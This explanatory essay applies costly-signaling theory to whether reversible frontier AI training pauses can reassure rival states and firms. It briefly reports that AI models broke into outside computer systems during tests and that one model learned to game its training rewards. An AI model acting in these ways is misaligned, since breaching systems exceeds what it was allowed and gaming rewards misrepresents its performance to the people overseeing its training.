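# Can an easily reversed AI pause reassure rival states and firms?

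## What an easily reversed AI pause is, and what rivals need to believe

A *reversible pause* stops some or all frontier AI training but leaves the chips, code, model weights and staff in place. A company that pauses this way can leave its data centre idle or use it for other work, and can start training again within days. A state that destroys a missile under inspection would find that harder to reverse, because it would need a factory, materials, money and a good deal of time to replace the missile, and other states may well notice the factory at work.

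"Frontier" here means at or near the highest capability reached so far. The frontier developers are a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind. People who want AI to advance more slowly usually hope that these rivals will slow down together, but a rival has little reason to join if it expects to lose by doing so. So it matters whether a pause that is so easy to reverse can give China, or a competing company, any reason to think that whoever pauses will not take advantage. This was mostly a theoretical question until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their training after their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

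A halted developer keeps nearly everything that put it at the frontier. It keeps its *compute* (the chips and data centres that train and run its models), its weights (the very large set of numbers that store what a model has learned), and its code, data, staff and contracts for power, buildings and customers. It can also resume the interrupted training run, because developers save copies of a model during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company noticed a model learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

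A developer that pauses loses time, and how much that matters depends on how close its rivals are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei's reason was that only a few months usually separate the top American companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On those figures, six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one. It is less certain that the developer would lose revenue or market position, because it can go on selling the models it already has and use chips that are not training a new model to serve customers.

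### How developers make a frontier model, and which part a pause stops

Developers begin training a new model with *pretraining*, in which they gradually adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, code and images. This can occupy a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, and the resulting model has learned a lot but is not yet very good at carrying out tasks. In *reinforcement learning*, the model then attempts tasks by trial and error, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Reinforcement learning is one of several "post-training" methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

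*Testing* takes place during and after training, as staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. *Internal use* comes next. The company's own engineers work with the model before the public can, partly to write code and run experiments for its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as the main reason progress had sped up since about the summer of that year. *Release* to customers is the last stage and the only one outsiders see directly. A large developer usually has several models at different stages at once.

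A "pause" can stop any one of these activities while the rest go on, and in 2026 there were examples of each:

- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
- Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, along with the riskier part of its reinforcement learning.
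- Anthropic later put off the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also adopted a trial limit on internal use, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable.
- OpenAI dropped a planned release, the subject of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

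Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies, "But neither is stopping." That description also fits the later measures. Rivals therefore need to know which activity a "pause" has stopped, and whether the chips have moved to another one.

### The vocabulary of signaling

Economists and international relations scholars have long studied how one party can learn another's intentions from its actions. The *sender* is the party that shows restraint, and the *receiver* is the rival that must interpret that restraint. If Anthropic delays a training run and officials in Beijing try to work out why, Anthropic is the sender and the officials are the receiver.

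The sender's hidden intention is its *type*, which here is either *cautious* or *racing*. A cautious developer would keep to a mutual slowdown, while a racing developer would exploit one, for example by agreeing to a joint halt while secretly preparing a bigger training run for the day its rivals stop. *Reassurance* means convincing a rival that one will not exploit its restraint, as when an American laboratory persuades a Chinese one that it would not use a joint halt to pull further ahead. A sender making a threat has the opposite task, because it must convince the receiver that it will act.

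A message is *cheap talk* if the sender gives up the same amount, or nothing, whether it is true or false. A chief executive's statement that the company puts safety first is cheap talk, because a racing company can publish the same sentence. A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere sender would lose too much by copying. Deleting the only copies of one's best model would be an example, since a company that meant to race would badly want them back. The Georgetown research centre CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss by backing down. It sorts these signals into four mechanisms (tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs). An act does not qualify under either definition merely because it burdens the sender. If a delay sets a cautious developer and a racing one back equally, and both can easily bear it,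 the receiver cannot use it to tell them apart.

*Breakout time*, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time a restrained party would need to reach a forbidden capability once it decided to. If a laboratory halts halfway through a four-month training run, and the finished model would exceed the agreed limit, its breakout time is two months plus the time needed to restart. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, an essay written shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, proposes a target of two to three years for AI. It also proposes destroying the weights of some existing models to reach that target.

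A reversible pause is weak by that measure because halting a training run, unlike destroying a missile, does not lengthen the breakout time. At best, it keeps the breakout time from shrinking further, and even that fails if staff keep finding better training methods during the halt.

### Three things a rival must believe

Suppose a developer announces that it has paused. Before a rival can safely slow down in response, it has to believe that the pause is happening, that the pause reflects the developer's intentions rather than its convenience, and that it will last long enough to matter. The rival can believe one of these without believing the others. For example, it may be quite sure that the developer's chips are idle but have no idea why.

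Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that the pause is happening at all. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that an insider would expose a fake pause. That is some protection, but a foreign ministry would hardly want to rely on it. Amodei proposed the firmer check of giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

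Convenience is harder to rule out because a halt can suit a company in many ways. A company may have just finished pretraining and want its chips for reinforcement learning anyway; another commenter on the same post asked whether Anthropic's delay was "part of a natural cycle rather than a meaningful pause". A company may need to repair its security after an accident. Or it may be ahead and want everyone to hold their places. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. This helps explain why Amodei insisted that the November delay followed no security incident, since others would have learned less about what the company wanted from a forced halt.

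Even a sincere pause may not show the intention that rivals care about. A developer that stops because it is afraid of its own model has shown that it worries about accidents, but its rival wants to know what it would do if the rival stopped too. A company can be very careful in its own laboratory and still race everybody else. Anthropic drew a similar distinction between pacing within one company, which means putting safety before speed in its own decisions, and pacing across the field, which needs coordination and which others should be able to verify. It placed the measures it had taken so far in the first category.

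Reversibility most weakens rivals' belief that the pause will last. Rivals will remember that in early 2026 Anthropic gave up an earlier pledge to pause on its own. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quoted co-founder Jared Kaplan's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the pause need not last for ever. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that an adversary needs confidence only until the strategic situation changes, for instance until the adversary catches up. Similarly, rivals need to trust a pause only until they have had time to answer in kind or negotiate a stronger agreement. A competing company might manage that in weeks. Governments are slower, and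 *AI breakout time* calls for at least a year of warning, partly because many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year.

### Why a state and a firm want different assurances

Rival firms fear losing customers, revenue and staff. Nolan described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) framed the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, reassurance would not help, because a laboratory certain of its rival's restraint would still race. Reassurance can help only if some developers would rather slow down together than win alone,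 and are racing because they expect the others to. Such a firm mainly needs assurance that its competitors will not use the slowdown to take its customers and that the same limits apply to all of them.

A rival state has a larger fear, which is that a country with overwhelming AI could use it to destroy the rival's independence. Patell and Guest call this "trampling" and argue that a government that expected it might consider a preventive attack. Such a government cares less about who sells the best product than about what Washington could do with the technology. One company's pause would not remove this fear, because its American competitors may carry on and its own government might press it to restart.

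A company also cannot count on foreign officials to treat it as a private business. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts, who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore see a company's pause as an act of the American government, even though the company cannot make promises on that government's behalf. CSET adds that companies may weigh losses differently from governments, so a loss of sales that impresses a competitor may mean little to a defence ministry.

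Rival firms and foreign states also differ in how much they care about the stage at which a developer stops. Cancelling a release relieves a competing firm, which has one fewer product to face. It offers a foreign state almost nothing, because the more capable model still exists, now out of sight in the developer's data centre. Delaying pretraining should matter more to the state because it postpones the next gain in capability.

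### The answers people give

Whether an easily reversed pause can reassure anyone has at least five answers in circulation, and some of them can be true together.

One worry is that such a pause is cheap talk. The state or firm announcing it gives up little, can end it at any time, and would make the same announcement if it meant to race. The LessWrong commenter who asked about natural cycles had this worry and called it "safety-washing".

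Others think the pause is real, if weak, evidence. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic was making several sacrifices at once, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, likewise described the delay as a considerable sacrifice. Even weak evidence may help reassure rivals. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries are probably unsure whether a decisive AI advantage is possible, whether America is on course for one, and whether America would abuse it. A little reassurance may be enough to keep such an uncertain rival from taking drastic action. Their argument concerns promises about how a state would use AI, but the reasoning also applies to halts in training.

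A more diplomatic view is that a pause need not prove intentions, as long as it shows seriousness and gets talks started. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the American government to send "a serious signal of engagement" at the September 2026 talks with China. Reversibility is an advantage here, because a government or firm is more likely to take a step it can undo. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a forum post, argues that rivals accept gradual, reciprocal limits more readily than sudden unilateral ones, and that developers who lengthen the gap between releases can shorten it again if an outsider defects.

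Others care only about whether a pause can be verified, not about its cost. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". An account from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a similar proposal, in which laboratories in several countries would suspend work together, provided that each could check the others. According to that account, a laboratory that stopped alone would achieve much less and would fall behind.

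At worst, rivals will see the pause as a manoeuvre no matter how much the pausing side gives up. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, said the American executives were calling for a slowdown to keep their hold on the market, and noted that the same companies were speeding up in computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. Such suspicion also exists outside China and outside governments. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) collected hostile comments from users, one of whom accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to become federally protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China. Someone who already believes this would take a greater sacrifice only as a sign that the companies expect to gain more from the pause.

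## When a pause carries information: the theory of costly signals

People who suspect that a pause is a manoeuvre reason that a company with bad intentions might have paused too. Signaling theorists start from the same thought. To judge how much a rival can learn from a pause, they work out what each type of developer would do in the same position. If a cautious developer would pause and a racing one would keep training, the outcome is *separating*, and a rival who sees the pause learns which type it is dealing with. If both would pause, the outcome is *pooling*, and the pause doesn't help the rival tell them apart.

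The idea came from economics. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek traces it to Michael Spence, who in the 1970s described two ways a seller can convince buyers who cannot judge the goods. The seller can do something in advance that would cost a seller of poor goods more, or offer a contract whose terms depend on what the buyer later finds. One such contract is a guarantee on a used car, which a dealer in bad cars could not afford to honour.

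### Fearon: paying now or risking a penalty later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described two ways leaders can show other governments what they would fight for. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops, or *tie hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. The usual penalty is an *audience cost*, the political damage voters inflict on a leader who makes a public commitment and then abandons it.

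The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes Fearon's game. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, such as territory. Each knows how much the territory is worth to itself but can only guess what it is worth to the other. The defender moves first and chooses a signal of size *m*, which may be zero. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it doesn't, the game ends and the defender keeps the territory. If it does, the defender must fight or back down. Fighting costs the defender *c*, and the defender wins with probability *p*, so if it values the territory at *v*, its average payoff from fighting is *pv − c*.

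A defender that sinks costs loses *m* before anyone challenges it. Fighting leaves it with *pv − c − m*, and backing down leaves it with *−m*. Because *m* is lost either way, the defender fights whenever *pv* is greater than *c*, just as it would have without the signal. The spending can still inform the challenger, because a defender that means to back down has less reason to spend.

If the defender ties its hands, *m* is the penalty for backing down. The defender then gets *pv − c* from fighting and *−m* from backing down, so a large enough penalty will make even a reluctant defender fight. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, accordingly reads Fearon's distinction as one between commitment and signaling. Tying hands changes the sender's incentives when it has to act, while sunk costs can only reveal preferences it already had.

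One of Fearon's two main results is that leaders never bluff in the equilibria of his model, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. They do not send a costly signal, or set up a penalty for backing down, and then give way to a challenge. If a modest signal were enough to deter challengers, every irresolute defender would send it and challengers would stop believing it. Yoder explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that a modest signal can even make the sender look irresolute. A defender that is sure to fight will never incur the penalty for backing down, so it may as well choose an enormous one, and choosing a small one reveals that a defender might back down. Fearon acknowledged that this reasoning does not seem to hold in every real case, and left the reason as a puzzle.

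The other result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A leader who mobilises troops has spent the money whether or not anyone challenges, whereas a leader who would be penalised for backing down loses nothing if no challenge comes. War becomes more likely because the challenger sometimes goes ahead anyway, and the defender then faces too large a penalty to retreat.

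All of this concerns threats, and a pause differs from a threat in what happens after it succeeds. When Fearon's defender deters a challenger, its willingness to fight is never tested. But once a pause has persuaded a rival to slow down too, a developer intent on racing has the most to gain by restarting. Any penalty meant to hold the developer to its word therefore has to apply after the rival has slowed down.

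### Where a reversible pause falls among Quek's four costs

Fearon's two costs differ in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on its later conduct. Quek pointed out that the other two combinations had no name. The sender incurs an *installment cost* later, whatever it does, and a *reducible cost* early, though it can recover the reducible cost by behaving as promised.

Quek's main example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. The money spent building the base is a sunk cost. The upkeep, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base, is an installment cost, and so is the continuing risk of an accident. When Washington announces the base, it has not yet incurred any of these costs.

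A pause also begins as an installment cost. When Anthropic announced that it would put off pretraining, the entire cost of the delay was still to come, and each week that passed turned part of it into a sunk cost.

| Cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | In a reversible pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | None | The weeks already lost, which are gone for good |
| Installment | Over time | None, if the sender cannot escape the payments | The weeks still to come and the running costs of idle chips, all of which end when training resumes |
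| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Nothing, unless the developer made a promise that somebody will enforce |
| Reducible | At once | The sender recovers the cost by keeping its word | Usually nothing |

Quek distinguishes installments that the sender cannot escape from those it can stop paying. A structure that would cost more to dismantle than to maintain commits its owner to the upkeep. A developer in a reversible pause can restart whenever it likes, so it is not committed to the remaining weeks, and a rival should discount them. Quek adds that a sender that can stop paying may also have to tie its hands before others believe the payments will continue. For a developer, that would mean a public promise with a penalty for breaking it, which a plain halt lacks.

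A developer can't recover the weeks it has already lost to a pause, but Fearon's algebra shows that those weeks do little to hold it to the pause. A company that has lost six weeks has lost them whether or not it restarts tomorrow. If anything, it is more tempted to restart than before, because its rivals have had six weeks to catch up and it may have new chips and better training methods waiting. Quek mentions in passing an inverse kind of reducible cost, which makes it less attractive to do what one said. A pause can come to resemble this if the case for restarting grows stronger every week.

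Ordinary reducible costs are common in international crises. Quek compares them to packing one's bags after a quarrel, which makes a threat to move out more believable because part of the work is already done. Kennedy's shelter programme during the Berlin crisis of 1961 would have done little for American forces in battle, but it would have made a war less terrible for civilians and so made the threat to fight easier to carry out. To send such a signal, a developer would need to spend money early on something that pays off only if it keeps to the pause. It might give a large deposit to a neutral party that returns the money when the pause ends on schedule. It might also spend heavily to convert its training cluster for an outside tenant, and recover that money only from a full year's rent.

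### Behaviour that is hard to fake

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked what kinds of behaviour an observer can trust. He called a statement or action a *signal* if its meaning rests on an understanding between the parties, as a diplomatic note's does. An *index* carries its own evidence because observers believe it to be "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions", a phrase that Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote in the roundtable introduced by Gavin, *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is, and says that scholars now speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead. The newer terms match Jervis's rather loosely, because an index need not be costly to the actor, as when a negotiator's hands shake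 from nerves.

Announcing a pause is a signal in Jervis's sense. A fall in a data centre's electricity use is closer to an index, although it is evidence of what the chips are doing, not why. That evidence weakens once the company knows that someone is monitoring its electricity use, since it can run other work on the same chips. Better indices of intention exist inside the company, such as what managers tell engineers to prepare for and whether the company is ordering hardware for a much larger run. Outsiders would learn more from these than from any public announcement, but they rarely see them.

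A friendly public stance may reassure rivals more than this suggests. *Costly Concealment* (2022) presents a formal model in which states can reassure each other by maintaining a cooperative public story. The model assumes that secrecy is costly for a hostile state that tells this story while making other plans, whereas the usual view treats the story as costless and therefore uninformative. A company that used a public pause to prepare its next big training run would have a similar problem keeping its own staff quiet. How much this protects a rival depends on how many people would need to know, and a few dozen engineers can probably prepare a lot.

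### How long a pause must be to separate the types

In an illustrative example, a developer is considering a pause of *T* weeks and expects its rival to respond by slowing down too. A cautious developer loses 1 unit for each week it pauses. A racing developer loses 3 because being ahead matters more to it. The rival's restraint is worth 12 units to a cautious developer and 18 to a racing one.

The cautious developer will pause if *T* is no more than 12. The racing developer loses 3*T* by pausing and gains 18, so it will pause only if *T* is no more than 6. Only the cautious developer, therefore, would pause for more than 6 weeks and up to 12. A nine-week pause would leave it 3 units better off, but would leave a racing developer 9 units worse off. A rival who sees a four-week pause can't learn which type of developer made it, since both types would gain from it. Neither type would pause for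 fifteen weeks.

The example so far assumes that the racing developer sits out the whole pause and gains only from its rival slowing down. Suppose instead that it can restart early, while the rival's training is still stopped, and that this raises its gain from 18 to 40. It would then copy any pause of up to 13.3 weeks. The cautious developer still won't pause for more than 12 weeks, so no pause length distinguishes the two. A racing developer that restarts early would copy even longer pauses than 13.3 weeks, because it loses nothing for the weeks it skips. If the rival stops training after four weeks, the racing developer has lost 12 units by then and can restart to gain its 40, however long a pause it announced.

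Much the same happens without any exploitation if the developer can put its idle chips to other paid work. If the racing developer's gain stays at 18 but serving customers or renting out capacity cuts its weekly cost from 3 to 1, it would copy a pause of up to 18 weeks, while the cautious developer would again give up at 12. The cautious developer could rent out its chips too. If this also cut its cost by two-thirds, it could hold out for 36 weeks, and the types would separate again, but only in pauses longer than 18 weeks. If the rent covered the whole cost of pausing for both developers, a rival could learn nothing from a pause of any length.

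A pause of some length can distinguish the two developers only if the ratio of the racing developer's weekly cost to the cautious one's is greater than the ratio of their gains. In the original example, the racing developer's weekly cost was three times the cautious one's, and its gain was one and a half times as high. Early restarting raised the ratio of gains above three, and paid work for the chips made the weekly costs equal. The absolute size of the cost matters little. If every week cost both developers 5 units, a pause would look very costly, but the racing developer would accept 3.6 weeks and the cautious one only 2.4.

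This is why Amodei's description of a six-week delay as "very substantial" does not settle much. He may well be right about the cost, but a rival would want to know whether the same delay would have been even more costly for a company that meant to race. Such a company places more value on each week of lead, but it may also expect to win the weeks back by breaking the pause.

### When a pause only shifts the odds

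Real developers are less predictable than the ones in the example. A racing company sometimes stops because of an accident or a shortage of chips, and a cautious one sometimes carries on because its investors insist. So a pause changes how likely it is that the developer is cautious, but doesn't settle the matter.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose that a rival starts out thinking there is a 0.3 chance that the developer is cautious, and believes that cautious developers pause with probability 0.8. If racing developers pause with probability *r*, the chance that a developer which has just paused is cautious is

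(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × *r*).

If *r* is 0.4, a developer that pauses has a 0.24 / 0.52 chance of being cautious, or about 0.46. If *r* is 0.1, the chance rises to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. If racing developers pause as often as cautious ones, it stays at 0.3, the rival's starting estimate. Failing to pause is also informative, since with *r* at 0.1, a developer that carries on training has less than a 0.09 chance of being cautious.

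Whether a belief of 0.46 is high enough depends on how much the rival could lose compared with what it could gain. If it would lose twice as much to a racing developer as it would gain from mutual restraint, it should slow down only when it is more than two-thirds sure that the developer is cautious. A belief of 0.77 is above that threshold, but 0.46 is not. Suppose, though, that the rival keeps its chips, staff and saved models ready so that it can restart as soon as it notices something wrong, and its possible loss falls to half of its possible gain. It then needs to be only more than one-third sure, so 0.46 is enough. An easily reversed pause may therefore be weak evidence of caution but still enough to justify an easily reversed pause by the rival.

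### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Yoder argues that states have more trouble proving their goodwill than their willingness to fight. This problem arises only when the receiver is unsure of the sender's goals and those goals are not so hostile that the sender would rather pursue them at once. The receiver must also be able to protect itself in a way that hurts the sender, since otherwise the sender would have no reason to reassure it. AI competition meets these conditions fairly well. A Chinese laboratory that distrusts an American one can speed up its own training, which the American laboratory would not want.

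Scholars of reassurance would call a racing developer untrustworthy and model its preferences as those of a prisoner's dilemma. They would call a cautious developer trustworthy and model its preferences as those of a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side likes mutual cooperation best but cooperates only if it expects the other to.

A state that wants to look tough can usually find a signal that does an honest sender little harm. A public threat does no harm to a leader who will carry it out, and weapons bought to impress an enemy are also useful for fighting it. Signals of restraint tend to hurt even honest senders. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour is weaker against all the others, and Yoder finds the same drawback in most of the reassuring steps scholars have proposed. Similarly, if Anthropic paused to reassure Chinese laboratories, it would also lose ground to OpenAI and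 Google. Cautious developers may therefore be willing to pause only briefly, if at all, and brief pauses are the easiest for a racing developer to copy.

Tying hands is also harder when the promise is one of restraint. Voters who dislike a foreign rival have little reason to punish a leader for going back on a concession to it, and Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Allies could punish the leader instead, but only if they disapproved of the change and could turn to another partner. An American president who ended a pause to stay ahead of China might lose no political support and might even gain some. A company that ended a pause would disappoint some of its staff but please many customers.

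Receivers also often cannot tell which of the sender's aims an act serves. Yoder gives the example of China's conduct in the South China Sea, which could be aimed at natural resources and national identity or at control of the trade routes. The United States could accept the first aim much more easily than the second, so China has reason to claim the first whether or not it is true. States bargaining over a known dispute have the opposite incentive, because admitting what they want most helps them get it. A developer that pauses training but keeps buying chips can say that the chips are for serving customers. That may be true, but a developer that is racing would give the same explanation.

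Growing power makes reassurance harder still, because a rising state has reason to behave well until it no longer needs to, but Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. A good reassuring step is therefore large enough that an untrustworthy sender would not copy it, but small enough that a trustworthy sender would survive if the other side took advantage. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, contrast the hopeful view that well-meaning states should always be able to find such a step with the "offensive realist" view that states have to assume the worst about each other.

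The pause example can illustrate Kydd's condition if the rival might not respond to a five-week pause. The cautious developer loses 5 units by pausing and gains 12 if the rival responds, so it will pause if it thinks the chance of a response is at least 42 per cent. The racing developer loses 15 and gains 18, so it needs a chance of at least 83 per cent. If both put the chance at 60 per cent, only the cautious one pauses. Five weeks was too short to separate them when the rival was certain to respond, so some doubt about the response can make a short pause more informative. But if the racing developer can restart early and gain 40, it needs a chance of only 38 per cent. It is then more willing than the cautious developer to take the risk, and Kydd's condition fails.

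Reversibility makes it easier to keep the step small enough that a developer can survive it if its rival fails to respond. A cautious developer that can restart within days does not have to risk its whole position on a rival's good faith, so it may agree to a pause that it would never risk if stopping were permanent. But reversibility protects a racing developer in the same way. A reversible pause suits Kydd's purpose best when the developer can restart quickly if its rival fails to respond, but cannot restart once the rival has responded. A promise to stay paused for as long as the rival does would meet this condition, if anyone could enforce it.

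### Costly signals in AI, and whether states tie their hands

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied the four costs to AI in 2023. Its examples of tying hands are public commitments to test AI models and votes in international bodies. Sunk costs include licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs include continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that track how data centres use their chips. Reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can better understand.

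Some of these examples fit the theory better than others. A public commitment to test a model binds a company only if someone will penalize it for skipping the tests. Interpretability research is more promising, since a developer that intends to move slowly may recover the money through safer products, while one in a hurry would benefit less. Chip accounting would also make a restart harder to hide if outsiders could read the results, which an expense alone would not do.

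CSET studied military AI, the American government's promotion of AI that respects democratic values, and how companies developed and released large language models. The study of companies includes a forerunner of the pauses of 2026. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and CSET classed the delay as an installment cost, which Anthropic could not offset over time. CSET thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. Anthropic presumably did give up revenue. Whether the delay distinguished it from a less careful company depends on how much such a company would have lost by waiting, and a young firm with few customers might not have lost much.

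CSET also warned that signals can go wrong in ways simple models leave out. American statements about democratic AI may alienate partners who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. A company that opens itself to inspection to prove its restraint may compromise its security or its users' privacy. CSET thought that commitments gain credibility when public officials and company leaders send compatible messages. A company that pauses while its government is urging the industry to go faster therefore risks losing credibility.

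Tied hands are the cost that a reversible pause most obviously lacks, but states may rarely accept that cost anyway. Fearon thought that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands to sinking costs. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states hardly ever tie their hands. Thomas Schelling and others had described the Cold War as full of binding commitments, including alliance treaties, small "tripwire" forces whose deaths would force a larger intervention, and machines that might retaliate without a human decision. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough for a member to stay out of a war without breaking it, and that the Soviet "Perimeter" system never gave computers the ability to start a nuclear war. He argues that leaders avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and that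 they prefer to sink costs, which adds to their credibility and leaves their options open.

Reiter limits the claim to commitments to go to war. In other areas, he says, people weigh credibility against flexibility and will bind themselves when inflexibility is less dangerous. An AI pause could resemble either kind of commitment. A government that sees AI mainly as an industry might accept a binding pause much as it accepts a trade agreement. A government that believes a rival with a large lead could threaten its survival will probably fear being stuck in the wrong pause about as much as being stuck in the wrong war, and will want a way out.

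If even cautious governments insist on being able to end a pause, a rival can conclude less from the lack of a binding promise. In Fearon's model, a sender that accepts only a small penalty reveals that it is dishonest, because an honest sender would have accepted a large one. That inference fails when honest senders also fear large penalties. Beijing could not then treat an American pause with an exit clause as proof of bad faith, since a cautious administration would have asked for the clause too. Beijing would have no proof of good faith either, and would have to judge the pause by how many weeks of development the United States had lost and how much more that delay would have hurt an administration that meant to race.

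## How growing stakes, changing leaders and repeated steps affect a promise of restraint

In the examples so far, a racing developer played for a fixed prize, the same people stayed in charge, and each side acted only once. In reality, the prize may grow with every new model, and leaders who promised restraint may leave or change their minds. Both make a promise of restraint harder to believe. Rivals may also have to deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint easier to sustain and is the best theoretical argument for an easily reversed pause.

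### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest study growing stakes and changing leaders in an extreme case. They imagine the United States close to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let it get its way through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI can give a country this advantage, partly because the country would have to make itself nearly safe from retaliation. Even so, a rival that feared such an advantage might strike first unless it trusted the United States' promise not to use it.

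A pause involves a different promise from the one Patell and Guest study. They consider a country that has a decisive advantage and does not use it, while a developer that pauses delays acquiring one. They deliberately leave aside ways to prevent such an advantage, such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities between countries or not building superintelligence at all. Each of their results therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to a pause.

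The *power shift problem* is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the country making it is far stronger. A government's good behavior while others can still hurt it doesn't show how it would behave once they can't. If powerful AI makes the economy grow very fast, a financial penalty that looks enormous now may be trivial by the time the government is tempted to break its word. Damage to its reputation may matter less too, because other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state would need their cooperation less.

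The paper's appendix models this as a simple game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and it chooses a signal of size *m*. A rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose *c*. If there is no war, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *V<sub>D</sub>* to an aggressive United States and nothing extra to a restrained one. If the United States exploits its advantage, the rival loses *V<sub>B</sub>*, which is more than it would lose in a war.

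Suppose that *c* is 10 and *V<sub>D</sub>* is 40, and that the signal is a sunk cost. A restrained United States would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 50, because it would avoid the same war and also gain 40 later. It will therefore copy any signal that a restrained government would be willing to pay for. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the United States pays them whatever it does with its advantage. The insincere government has more reason to spend than the sincere one, which reverses the game about threats, where a defender that meant to back down had less reason to spend money than one that meant to fight.

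With tied hands, by contrast, the United States loses *m* only if it exploits its advantage, and a penalty of at least 40 will stop even an aggressive government from doing so. Both types of government then accept the penalty, so the rival doesn't learn which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know. A penalty that large is hard to find because voters have little reason to punish a broken promise to a rival.

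Reducible costs have to be just as large, but they don't depend on anyone's willingness to punish, because the United States incurs them in advance. Patell and Guest therefore consider them among the more promising signals, though governments have hardly ever used them to show restraint. They also find that tied hands and reducible costs can separate the two types of government in one unusual case, where an aggressive government would rather fight at once than hold a decisive advantage and leave it unused, perhaps because it expects its rival to catch up. Sunk and installment costs cannot do so even then.

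### When the people in charge change

Governments replace their leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps most of all when they are about to become very powerful. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*. Most signaling models leave it out by treating the sender's type as fixed. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained government becomes aggressive with probability *p* before it gains its advantage. Let *V<sub>B</sub>* be the rival's loss if it loses its independence, and *c* its loss from a war. A rival that stays at peace expects to lose *pV<sub>B</sub>*, so it prefers peace only if *p* is no more than *c/V<sub>B</sub>*. If losing its independence would be ten times as bad as a war, the rival attacks when the chance that the government becomes aggressive is more than one in ten.

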